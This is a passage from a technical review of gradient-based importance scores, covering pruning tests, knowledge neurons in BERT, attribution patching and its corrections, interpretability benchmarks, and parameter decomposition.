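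Still, Frankle and colleagues did not identify a cause, and some choices of weights before or early in training do seem to be better than others. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes a method that gives each weight a probability of staying in the network. On ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10, shuffling its choices within layers lowered accuracy, especially when few weights remained. If some early choices are indeed better, SNIP and the other scores fail the shuffling test because of a weakness in the scores, and that failure isn't inevitable so early on.

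### Comparing layers by their scores

The ranking of layers in a trained network depends heavily on how one combines the scores of their weights. Averaging absolute scores tends to rank large layers lower. Persand and colleagues defend a similar preference for removing larger channels, arguing that if two channels matter equally, deleting the larger one saves more. This argument justifies deleting the larger channel but doesn't show that it matters less.

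Yvinec and colleagues compared ways of combining the scores within each layer to rank layers. Adding up absolute values gave the worst ranking, which they attribute to the sum's dependence on layer width. Taking the largest absolute score in each layer worked best in every case they tested, which suggests that a few sensitive weights can be more informative about a layer than its average score. But the networks were small, and no way of combining scores was satisfactory for transformers.

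### Randomisation tests for saliency maps

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a related check for saliency maps, which score the pixels of an input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), they replaced trained weights with random ones, throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network has learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images, and guided backpropagation passed a modified test on images with several objects. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result also depends on how one randomises the weights. Shuffling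 tests for pruning measure success more clearly, since they compare accuracy instead of the appearance of maps, but their results also vary with the network and the deletion rate.

### Language models

A brief search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the within-layer shuffling test on a trained language model. *Maximum Redundancy Pruning* (2025) keeps the score used within layers fixed and varies how many weights each layer loses, so it tests the layer proportions but not the choice of weights within each layer.

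The missing test would need no training. Datta and colleagues, for example, could count the weights their score selected in each weight matrix, mask the same number at random positions in that matrix, and compare the damage. Masking so few random weights would probably do little harm, which would show that the score identifies particular weights and not just sensitive layers. A stricter control would mask random weights of similar magnitude to those selected, to also test whether the gradient adds information beyond magnitude within a layer.

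## Do the scores find where a language model stores a fact or a skill?

Gradient-based scores can find neurons that affect how readily a language model recalls a fact. It is less clear whether these neurons store the fact, whether they affect only that fact, or whether changing them is the best way to edit the fact.

Suppose removing neuron A lowers a model's accuracy on every fact by 30 percentage points, while removing neuron B lowers it by 20 points on one fact and by 1 point on the others. A matters more to that one fact, but B is more specific to it. Neither result shows which neuron to edit. For example, if two neurons can each supply the answer "Dublin" without the other, removing only one of them doesn't change the answer, but changing its outgoing weights so that it strongly promotes "Cork" may.

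### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for facts in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They searched the neurons of its MLP blocks, which they view as a kind of memory. Each neuron's activation measures how well the text matches some pattern, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the block's output when active. BERT has 12 of these blocks with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total.

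To find the neurons for the capital of Ireland, they give BERT the prompt "The capital of Ireland is __". For a neuron with activation a at the blank, the score is

a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

where P(z) is the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron's activation is z, and P′ is the slope of P. In practice they average the slope at 20 points.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score. Some of these may respond to the prompt's wording or grammar rather than to the fact, so they repeat the calculation with paraphrases, between eight and nine on average, and keep only the neurons that pass for most of them. The required share starts at 70%, and they raise or lower it in steps of 5 percentage points until the facts of a given relation, such as "capital of", have between two and five neurons each on average.

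Since the procedure adjusts its threshold to produce two to five neurons, a short list isn't evidence that BERT stores a fact in only a few neurons. The 20% threshold is also relative, so the procedure returns a list even for a prompt on which no neuron matters much. The paraphrases can expose a neuron that depends on one particular wording, but because they all share the same subject and answer, they can't expose one that promotes "Dublin" in any text about Ireland.

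### One neuron or a whole layer?

The formula follows a single-parameter path, changing one neuron while holding the others fixed. The score therefore equals the effect of removing that neuron, P(a) − P(0).

The reported running time suggests that Dai and colleagues actually scaled all the neurons of a layer together instead of moving each one separately. They needed 13.3 seconds on average to find the neurons for a fact with nine prompts. Moving each of the 36,864 neurons separately through 20 points for nine prompts would take about 6.6 million gradient calculations, or half a million per second, which is implausibly fast for the graphics cards they used. Scaling the 12 layers one at a time would take only 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160 calculations, or about 160 per second.

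If all of a layer's activations at the blank are scaled together, their scores add up to the effect of setting them all to zero. As in the series and backup functions, two neurons in a layer then each get about half of the total effect, whether the answer needs both of them or only one. The formula, which scales one neuron at a time, would give duplicates a score of 0. The layer version is therefore better at finding facts that several neurons in one layer hold in duplicate, but its scores don't predict the effect of removing a single neuron. Neither version reliably finds duplicates in different layers, because one copy keeps working while the other is scaled down.

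Both versions score a neuron's activation at one position in the text, whereas setting the neuron's outgoing weights to zero removes its effect at every position.

### Changing the neurons

Dai and colleagues tested the method on 27,738 facts from 34 relations. They set the activations of the selected neurons to zero or doubled them, and did the same for neurons selected by activation size alone, using the same two filters.

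| | Integrated score | Activation size |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability, neurons set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The changes are relative, so a fall of 29.03% would take a probability of 0.50 to about 0.35. BERT typically still gives the answer most of its original probability when all of the fact's knowledge neurons are turned off.

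The fall in probability is expected because a neuron's score already roughly estimates the effect of setting its activation to zero. The rise from doubling the activations is more independent evidence, as is a test on text from the web. In that test, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 on passages that mention both the subject and the answer, with the answer hidden, and 0.019 on passages that mention only the subject, with a random word hidden. The neurons therefore respond to more than the subject's name. But the only other score Dai and colleagues tried was activation size, a weak baseline, so the experiment can't show whether integration improves on activation times gradient or on direct removal.

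They also tried to erase whole relations. For each of four relations, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often across its facts and set their outgoing weights to zero. Erasing the neurons for places of birth raised perplexity by 106.6% on that relation and 1.1% on the others. For work locations, the increases were 141.2% and 10.1%. This is good evidence that the neurons are specific to a relation, but it doesn't show that they are specific to a single fact. The table also suggests that they are tied more to relations than to single facts, because two facts with the same relation share more than a quarter of their neurons.

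An open-source replication, *knowledge neurons*, produced similar results for suppression and amplification, except that suppression affected unrelated facts slightly more than in the original. Its documentation suggests this may be because some of the "unrelated" facts were the same fact in another form.

### Facts or word patterns?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They used sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun, and searched BERT for neurons that support the correct choice. One neuron appeared for 93% of the nouns paired with "this" and 75% of the nouns paired with "that", but for none paired with "these" or "those". Another appeared for every noun paired with "these" or "those", but for none paired with "this" or "that".

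When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, plural words such as "both" and "several" became less likely before plural nouns, although the search for the neuron had not used those words. So did "scattered", which usually precedes a plural noun but can grammatically precede a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". They conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

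The neurons for grammar and facts were also both mostly in the top layers, and their scores were about equally consistent across prompts. If the method finds a "number neuron" as easily as a "Dublin neuron", finding a neuron this way is not enough to show that it contains factual knowledge. Niu and colleagues propose that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns", which influence the next word but are not knowledge.

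Niu and colleagues also object that the neurons have too little influence. Suppressing them reversed the model's choice between the grammatical and ungrammatical form in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

Dai and colleagues' original paper contains a partial answer to this objection. They presented their experiments as a proof of concept and noted that some relations may be spread over more neurons, so better control would require changing more of them. That could well explain the weak effects. But it also weakens the claim that a handful of neurons store the fact, and changing more neurons raises the risk of damaging other facts. Choosing between two word forms is also a demanding test, because even a large shift in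 probability won't reverse the choice if the model initially gave one form a much higher probability.

The evidence from both papers fits the weaker claim that the method finds places where a small change shifts the probability of particular words. Niu and colleagues accept this and describe the neurons as places where information is highly concentrated, while the rest of the model determines the final output.

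### Planted text and memorised text

A more direct test is to compare the scores with a known answer. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created a known answer by planting text in a model. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models trained on older data. For each sentence, they picked MLP neurons at random, then fine-tuned only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model had memorised the sentence. The test covers two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, another family of language models.

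Each scoring method then selects a fixed share of the neurons in every layer. Its recall is the proportion of planted neurons that it selects. If Chang and colleagues planted the sentence in 100 neurons and the method selects 40 of them, its recall is 40%.

The known answer in this test is the set of planted neurons, which is not quite the same as the set whose removal would most damage the model's recall of the new sentence. For example, recall may rely on an untouched neuron that recognises the word "variant". A good estimate of removal effects should rank that neuron highly, but the test counts this as a mistake. Conversely, a planted neuron that is barely active on the sentence contributes almost nothing to recall, so a good estimate should rank it low.

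Chang and colleagues therefore added a test that uses passages models had memorised during their original training, which a model can continue almost word for word when given the start. They set the selected neurons to zero, then measured how many of the remaining tokens the model still predicted correctly and how many edits separated its output from the original. A method succeeds if zeroing the neurons it selects makes the model forget the target passage but not the other passages it has memorised. The test measures the effect of removing neurons instead of recall, because nobody knows which neurons are the right ones here.

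They compared five methods:

| Method | How it selects neurons |
|---|---|
| Activations | by how strongly they respond to the passage |
| Integrated gradients | by Dai and colleagues' score |
| Zero-Out | by removing neurons and measuring the effect directly |
| Slimming | by learning a mask that switches off neurons |
| Hard Concrete | by learning a mask, with gates that can close completely |

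Both tests ranked the five methods in the same order. Chang and colleagues found all five promising, but the learned masks, which they adapted from network pruning, performed well on both tests, especially Hard Concrete. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected made the model forget 57.7% of the target tokens on average. Hard Concrete plausibly succeeds because it adjusts all the gates together, so it can account for neurons that compensate for each other, which removing neurons one at a time can't do.

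Pythia-6.9B has about 524,000 MLP neurons, so 0.5% is about 2,600, far more than the two to five per fact in Dai and colleagues' lists. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a passage contains many words and a fact in the BERT experiments requires only one. But a fixed quota of neurons per layer avoids the impression that the method measures how many neurons a memory occupies.

With every method, the neurons that made a model forget one passage also affected its memory of others, and no method balanced forgetting that passage with preserving the others well. A neuron's high score on one passage is therefore not enough to show that it is specific to that passage. Showing this also requires computing scores or measuring damage on other passages.

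Low damage to other knowledge isn't enough to show that a score has found where a fact is stored either, because removing neurons that do nothing causes no damage. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) reports such a case in models that process images and text. An earlier method for choosing neurons affected other knowledge the least, but it also suppressed the target less effectively, which suggests that its neurons weren't closely tied to any particular knowledge.

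### Finding a fact and editing it

Dai and colleagues also edited their selected neurons to replace one answer with another. For each neuron, they subtracted the old answer's word vector from the outgoing weights and added eight times the new answer's. BERT then stopped giving the old answer 48.5% of the time and gave the new one 34.4% of the time. When they edited random neurons the same way, BERT stopped giving the old answer 4.7% of the time and never gave the new one. The score helps to choose neurons for editing, but a comparison with random neurons can't show that the highest-scoring neurons are the best choice.

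*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023) examines this question using causal tracing, which doesn't use gradients. As Niu and colleagues describe it, causal tracing adds noise to the words for the subject so that the model gives a wrong answer, then restores one internal state at a time to its original value. If restoring a state brings back the right answer, that state is supposed to be involved in recalling the fact. ROME, a method for editing MLP weights, is based on this kind of evidence.

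Hase and colleagues found that the results of causal tracing did not match the effects of ROME edits, which Chang and colleagues summarise as a lack of correlation between localisation and editing success. This undermines the common argument that a successful edit confirms where the model stored the fact. The finding doesn't automatically apply to gradient-based scores, because restoring a state in a disrupted model is different from removing a neuron from an intact one. But there is no general reason to expect gradient-based scores to match the effects of edits either, because an edit can override a fact from a place that had no part in recalling it, as in the example of Dublin and Cork.

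Niu and colleagues accept the finding but not the conclusion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help in changing its behaviour. They attribute the finding to the narrow focus on MLP weights, and expect that tracing the whole computation, including attention, would lead to better edits.

They also show that an edit can succeed without changing what one would normally call knowledge. ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer in 96% to 100% of cases. But after an edit that changed the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. After they edited the model to send people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist. A test of editing therefore needs paraphrases of the new fact and questions about what follows from it.

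### Weights for a whole language

Researchers have also used gradient-based rankings to look for broader skills. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, ranked the individual weights of six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on novels in English, Chinese and French, and gave each weight a score for each language:

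score = |w| × Σ |∂L/∂w|

where the sum runs over the training steps. Because the score takes the absolute value of the gradient at every step, noise from the minibatches accumulates, as it does in Synaptic Intelligence. The score therefore measures how sensitive the loss is to the weight and doesn't estimate the effect of removing it.

Cui and colleagues looked for weights that serve all three languages by adding up the three scores, then set the top 1% to zero in each layer and each type of weight matrix. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity on English text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 150,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 150,000, so the damaged model did much worse than random guessing. The damage can't come from emptying a single layer, because Cui and colleagues took the same share from every layer. But the collapse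 is weak evidence for a set of weights devoted to language, because Datta and colleagues disabled a model by masking only about one weight in two million.

To find weights that serve one language, they converted the scores to percentile ranks and subtracted the higher of the other two languages' ranks from that language's rank. A weight at the 99th percentile for French, the 60th for English and the 55th for Chinese gets 0.99 − 0.60 = 0.39. This measures selectivity more than importance. A weight at the 60th percentile for French and the 10th and 5th for the others gets 0.50, so it ranks above the first weight for French although it matters less to French.

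Cui and colleagues then tested how well each damaged model predicted brain activity. They used scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language, and fitted a linear model to predict activity at each point in the brain from the language model's final-layer activations. Deleting the shared weights reduced the correlation between predicted and measured activity by 60.32% on average. Deleting language-specific weights had smaller effects and left the models largely functional.

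One of the study's two useful controls deletes random weights, to test whether any deletion would have the same effect. Cui and colleagues say this control makes it less plausible that general damage alone explains the effect, but doesn't rule it out, because deleting the shared weights damages the model so severely. They suggest varying the number of deleted weights and comparing deletions that do equal damage to the model's predictions of text. Random weights of the same magnitude would also be a fairer comparison, since the score favours large weights.

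The other control compares languages. In Mistral-8B, for example, deleting the weights for a language reduced the predictions for native speakers of that language more than deleting the weights for another language did. This is better evidence of specificity, because the deletions are the same size and use the same kind of ranking. The separation wasn't complete, since deleting the English or French weights affected the predictions for both English and French speakers more than those for Chinese speakers, as one might expect if related languages share some weights.

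Neither control shows whether a different ranking would have found more important or more specific weights. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to find the weights that matter for a model's safety behaviour. It found that ranking by weight times gradient usually did better than random choice and the other existing methods, but worse than the paper's own score, which is also first-order.

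## When do gradients miss a component that matters?

Gradients miss an important component when the output is flat around the component's current value, or when the component has large effects that nearly cancel. They also miss components that others can replace, but removing a component and measuring the damage misses these too. Most of the evidence comes from language models, where researchers have compared gradient estimates with the exact effect of changing one activation.

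### Attribution patching

To find out which components a language model uses for a task, researchers often swap activations between two prompts, a method called activation patching. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use one prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in, and another that names Beijing instead. They run the model on the Barcelona prompt, replace one component's activation with its value from the Beijing prompt, and measure how much the loss for "Spain" changes. This replacement is a value the component takes on real text, which may not be true if the activation is set to zero.

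Each exact measurement takes a forward pass. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, counting each neuron once per position. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂f/∂a

Here a is the activation on the original prompt, a′ is its value on the contrasting prompt, and the gradient is taken on the original prompt. If a is 2, a′ is 0.5, and the gradient is 3, the estimated change in f is (0.5 − 2) × 3 = −4.5.

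The attribution patching estimate is the first-order score with a different replacement value, a′. Kramár and colleagues trace the formula back to pruning research, including that of Molchanov and colleagues. If a′ is zero, the sum of a neuron's estimates over all positions in the text equals minus the slope for its gate, and therefore minus the sum of the first-order scores of its outgoing weights. When attribution patching fails, first-order scores for weights therefore tend to fail in a similar way. For example, the weights that produce a saturated attention score also have tiny gradients.

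### A saturated softmax

An attention head scores each position it might read from by taking the dot product of that position's key vector and the query vector of the position that is reading. A softmax then turns the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1. If one score is far above the others, its attention weight is almost 1, and a small change in the score hardly affects the weight.

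Suppose a head can read from two positions, with scores of 8 and 0. The attention weight of the first position is

s = e⁸ ÷ (e⁸ + e⁰) = 0.99966

Let f equal s. The slope of s with respect to the first score is s(1 − s) = 0.000335. If the first score is −8 on the contrasting prompt, attribution patching estimates a change of −16 × 0.000335 = −0.0054. But s actually falls to 0.0003, a change of −0.9993, so the estimate is too small by a factor of 186. The gradient estimate fails in the same way on the saturation toy function.

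Gradients can also overestimate an effect. If both scores start at 0, the slope is 0.25, so raising the first score by 16 gives an estimated change of 4, although s can rise by at most 0.5. Kramár and colleagues worry less about overestimates because they use the estimates only to decide which components to measure exactly, starting with the highest estimates. Measuring an overestimated component reveals the error, but an underestimated one may rank too low to be measured.

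They fix this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, f changes by 1 per unit of s, so the corrected estimate of −0.9993 is exact. For keys, the direct calculation takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the text length. This falls to the square because changing one key scales the attention weights of all the other positions by a common factor. Correcting all the keys and queries takes less computation than two forward passes.

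### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. If the two effects have opposite signs, a small error in estimating one can make the component look unimportant. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the effect through a later layer is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01.

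To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop, which drops each layer in turn by setting the gradient through it to zero, then estimates every component's effect again. A component's score is the sum of the absolute values of its estimates, divided by the number of layers minus one because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero. In a model with 24 layers, dropping the layer that carries the −0.99 gives an estimate of 1.00, while dropping any of the 22 other layers leaves it at 0.01. The score is (1.00 + 22 × 0.01) ÷ 23 ≈ 0.05, which is half the true effect but five times the original estimate. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, or about half that if one reuses intermediate results.

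AtP* combines both fixes. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, mainly by measuring how many forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects. They also plotted true rank against estimated rank for the largest model, but didn't report how many missed components each fix recovered. On the Barcelona prompt, plain attribution patching ranked many influential keys and queries far too low, and recomputing the softmax accounted for most of the improvement.

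GradDrop significantly improved the ranks of the largest neurons that the plain method had missed. In three highlighted cases, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. A ratio well above 1 indicates that direct and indirect effects partly cancel, which can explain the first two cases but not the third.

Cancellation tends to depend on the pair of prompts, so GradDrop helps less when averaging over many pairs. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP* for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend correcting only the softmax for attention components and using plain attribution patching for neurons.

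Either fix can still leave an important component out of the top of the list. To check for this, Kramár and colleagues patch random sets of components, then compare the sets that include a given component with those that don't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect that the ranking has missed. The check assumes that the effects of components roughly add up, so interactions between them bias it. If the interactions are pairwise, the bias is the probability of including each component in a set times the sum of the given component's interactions with all the others.

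### When other components compensate

An exact intervention on a component reveals its effect despite saturation or cancellation, but may not if another component compensates for the change, which is known as self-repair. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) lists three sources of self-repair that earlier research identified: backup attention heads, neurons that normally erase information, and normalisation layers. It adds a fourth, the softmax inside attention.

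Suppose an attention head reads from three positions with weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The first two positions contain the same information, with value 1, and the third has value 0, so the output is 0.98. Removing the first position shifts almost all of its weight to the second, and the output falls by only 0.02. Removing the first two together lowers the output by 0.98, so the head behaves like the backup toy function.

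Edin and colleagues show that the gradient for the score of position j is

∂f/∂(score j) = s_j × Σ s_k (g_j − g_k)

where s_k is the attention weight of position k and g_k is the gradient of f with respect to that attention weight. Interchangeable positions have equal values of g, so they contribute nothing to each other's gradients. In the example, the first score has a gradient of 0.49 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.0098. This correctly indicates that removing one position does little damage, but it doesn't reveal how much the two positions matter together.

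Edin and colleagues searched for such cases among the most important 1% of attention weights in several language models. They found some in every input, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset.

### Changing the backward pass

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) alters three steps of the backward pass without changing the network's output. It is meant to estimate what happens when several interacting components change together.

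In attention, GIM recomputes the softmax with all the scores halved, which evens out the attention weights. In the example, they become 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092, and the product in the formula rises from 0.0098 to 0.042. Halving the scores also halves the gradient, but the result is still about twice the original value. Edin and colleagues chose this technique because it approximated the effect of joint removal in experiments; they did not derive it from theory.

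GIM also treats the divisor in each normalisation layer as a constant. When a component is removed, the total signal usually shrinks, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. An ordinary gradient includes this compensation, which lowers the component's score. But Kramár and colleagues found that, in a toy model consisting only of normalisation, freezing the divisor mostly increases the error for small changes. It helps when the new activation has a similar length but points in a very different direction.

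The third change applies to products such as query times key, where both factors depend on the same input. If the input is 3 and the two weights are 4 and 5, the query is 12, the key is 15 and the product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but input times gradient gives 360 because it adds the effects through the query and the key, each calculated with the other factor at its full value. GIM therefore divides the gradient by 2. Integrating the gradient from a zero input gives the same correction because the product scales with the square of the input. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too crude for a component that affects the query much more than the key.

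The new softmax gradient may be the least important of the three changes. Edin and colleagues tested them by scoring input words and measuring how much the model's prediction weakened without the highest-scoring ones. For Gemma-2 2B on yes-or-no questions, GIM scored 0.59, compared with 0.53 without the softmax change, 0.37 without the frozen divisors and 0.09 without the halving.

### Integrating between two prompts

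Edge attribution patching scores each connection between two components by multiplying the change in one component's output by the gradient at the other's input. Hanna and colleagues (2024) developed a version that uses integrated gradients along a path between the two prompts. Li and Subramani explain that this keeps the score from depending only on the gradient at the original prompt, which may be near zero.

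In the example with two positions, averaging the slope with the first score set to 6.4, 3.2, 0, −3.2 and −6.4 gives 0.0657. Multiplying by −16 gives −1.05, which is 5% too large in magnitude. Five points are enough to correct a 186-fold error here because one of them falls where the softmax is steep.

Researchers use two versions of the path. One moves the input vectors from the first prompt to the second, so every component changes at once and a single path serves the whole model. The activations inside the model may not follow straight lines on this path, so the scores aren't guaranteed to add up to the change in f. The other version moves the activations instead, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that when the path has a single point, the standard implementation of the input version computes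 the gradient at the contrasting prompt, while the plain method computes it at the original one.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on four language models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks were to name the person who receives something, add or subtract numbers of up to two digits, answer multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answer school science questions at two levels of difficulty. The comparison covered 11 of the possible pairings of model and task.

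For each method, Mueller and colleagues keep the highest-scoring connections and give all the others their values from the contrasting prompt. They measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains, where 0 means none and 1 means as much as in the intact model. They repeat this with ten different shares of the connections kept, from 0.1% to 100%, and calculate two scores. The performance score is the average of these measurements, and higher is better. It can exceed 1 because replacing the values of connections that favour the wrong answer can strengthen the preference for the right one. The distance score is the average gap between the measurements and 1, and lower is better.

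Measuring every connection exactly was feasible in only three of the combinations. The table gives distance scores from Mueller and colleagues and performance scores from Edin and colleagues on the same benchmark. The integrated version is the one that moves the inputs, using five points.

| Method | Distance: GPT-2, names | Distance: Qwen, names | Distance: Qwen, colours | Performance: GPT-2, names | Performance: Qwen, names | Performance: Qwen, colours |
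|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Plain gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradient | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

On Qwen, exact measurement had much worse distance scores than either gradient method. Mueller and colleagues suggest this could be because they ran exact measurement on fewer examples, since it is so slow, or because the effects of changing connections one at a time don't predict the effect of changing many. The benchmark therefore tests how well a method selects a set of connections rather than how accurately it estimates each effect.

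Across the 11 combinations, the distance score averages 0.075 for the plain gradient and 0.068 for the integrated version. By this score, the integrated version did better in four combinations, worse in three and the same in four. By performance score, it did better in all 11, averaging 1.56 compared with 0.93 for the plain gradient.

The two measures probably disagree because the distance score uses the absolute values of the gradient scores, while the performance score also depends on their signs. The plain gradient seems to identify influential connections well but to be less reliable for predicting whether they help or harm the right answer. On Qwen's name task, it did far better than random selection on the distance score but no better on the performance score.

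GIM had an average performance score of 2.13 and beat the integrated version in every combination, but its distance scores were only comparable to that version's. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM, too, may have performed better because it distinguishes positive from negative effects.

### Errors in single effects

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with exact patching of one component at a time, mostly attention heads. For the five components with the largest true effects, they divided the average error in the estimates by the range of true effects. The table gives some of the results for two tasks, supplying a recipient's name and recalling a fact. The integrated version uses ten points and a separate path for each component.

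| Model and task | Plain gradient | Integrated gradient | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 3.30% | 54.71% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80% | 3.16% | 24.75% |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.53% | 6.63% | 25.65% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 17.26% | 34.07% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 40.57% | 77.68% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 63.91% | 75.07% |

GIM was significantly worse than the plain gradient in 12 of 13 comparisons. This is consistent with its strong benchmark results, since a method designed to estimate joint effects should estimate individual effects poorly.

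The results for integration are harder to explain. When only one component changes, the integrated score should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. But on the name task in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.26% with 10 points and 18.77% with about four times the computation, so too few points can't be the main source of the error. The estimates and the exact measurements may not measure exactly the same change. If so, the table overstates the gradients' error.

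Zhang and Wang propose adding the curvature term of the Taylor expansion. They argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, so correcting only the nearest nonlinear step isn't enough. In the text, they report that their correction reduces the error for attention heads by 72–90%, but most reductions in their main table are between 4% and 62%, and in one case the error more than doubles. Curvature at a single point also can't correct for deep saturation. In the example with two positions, it changes the estimate from −0.005 to −0.048, which is still about 20 times too small.

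The correction also takes one forward and two backward passes per component and prompt. Exact patching takes only one forward pass, so the correction is useful mainly for understanding the errors.

### Agreement between the rankings

Gradient estimates can rank heads fairly accurately even where the estimated effects are inaccurate. Zhang and Wang report rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between gradient estimates and exact effects that range from 0.35 for Pythia-410M to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall. If there are no ties, the two rankings put about 68% and 86% of pairs of heads in the same order, respectively. The highest agreement was on a task where the error in the largest effects was 51.71%.

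In GPT-2, attribution patching recovered 95% of the 20 most important heads on the name task, but it can still badly misrank individual heads. One head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the gradient, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. On a task where GPT-2 compares two-digit numbers, an average of 70.1% of the top five heads by gradient were also in the true top five.

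The errors also follow a pattern. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a small test on GPT-2, and that each component's error was similar from prompt to prompt. On a single prompt, many errors had the same sign. The paper's method therefore measures a small sample of components exactly, shifts all the remaining estimates by the sample's median error, and uses the rest of the budget to measure the components with the largest estimates.

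For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, shifting the estimates by a common amount reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same computing time only on measuring the components with the largest estimates. But a common shift can't change the signed order of the components it applies to, so it improves the estimated sizes more than the ranking. Corrections learned separately for each component can change the order. On factual recall, they cut the error in effects averaged over many prompts by 75% to 79%.

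### Where the estimates did well

In tests by Kramár and colleagues, attribution patching still found the most important components with less computation than any of the alternatives. These included patching random sets or blocks of components and measuring promising ones individually. Attribution patching did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated passages than on prompts written to isolate one behaviour. Kramár and colleagues expect it to work best for small components such as neurons and attention heads, because replacing a whole layer is a larger change, which is less likely to have a linear effect.

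*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) supports this caution about layers. It compared attribution patching with exact patching of whole layers in models that control robots, and found that how well they agreed depended on the model. In one model, π₀.₅, the gradient estimates followed the exact effects reasonably well in early layers for most changes to the instructions, but increasingly underestimated them in later layers. For changes to directions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the exact effect was negative.

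## Why did parameter decomposition replace gradient scores with ablation?

Parameter decomposition splits a trained network's weights into parts that each do one job. The first version used gradient scores to choose which parts to train on each input, and its developers suspected that errors in these scores made training fragile. Two later versions instead learn which parts matter by removing them in many combinations, although the latest still uses gradients to measure how the parts affect each other.

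A score for a weight, neuron or attention head takes that unit for granted. But a network may spread one job over many neurons, and use each neuron for several jobs. Parameter decomposition therefore lists all the network's weights as one long vector θ and writes it as a sum of C components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component is a vector with one entry per weight, and removing it means subtracting it from θ. If a component contains one trained weight and zeros elsewhere, this is the same as deleting that weight. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) looks for simple components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. For example, the fact that the sky is blue may be stored across several layers. One component could hold all of it, and removing that component should change the output only on inputs that use the fact.

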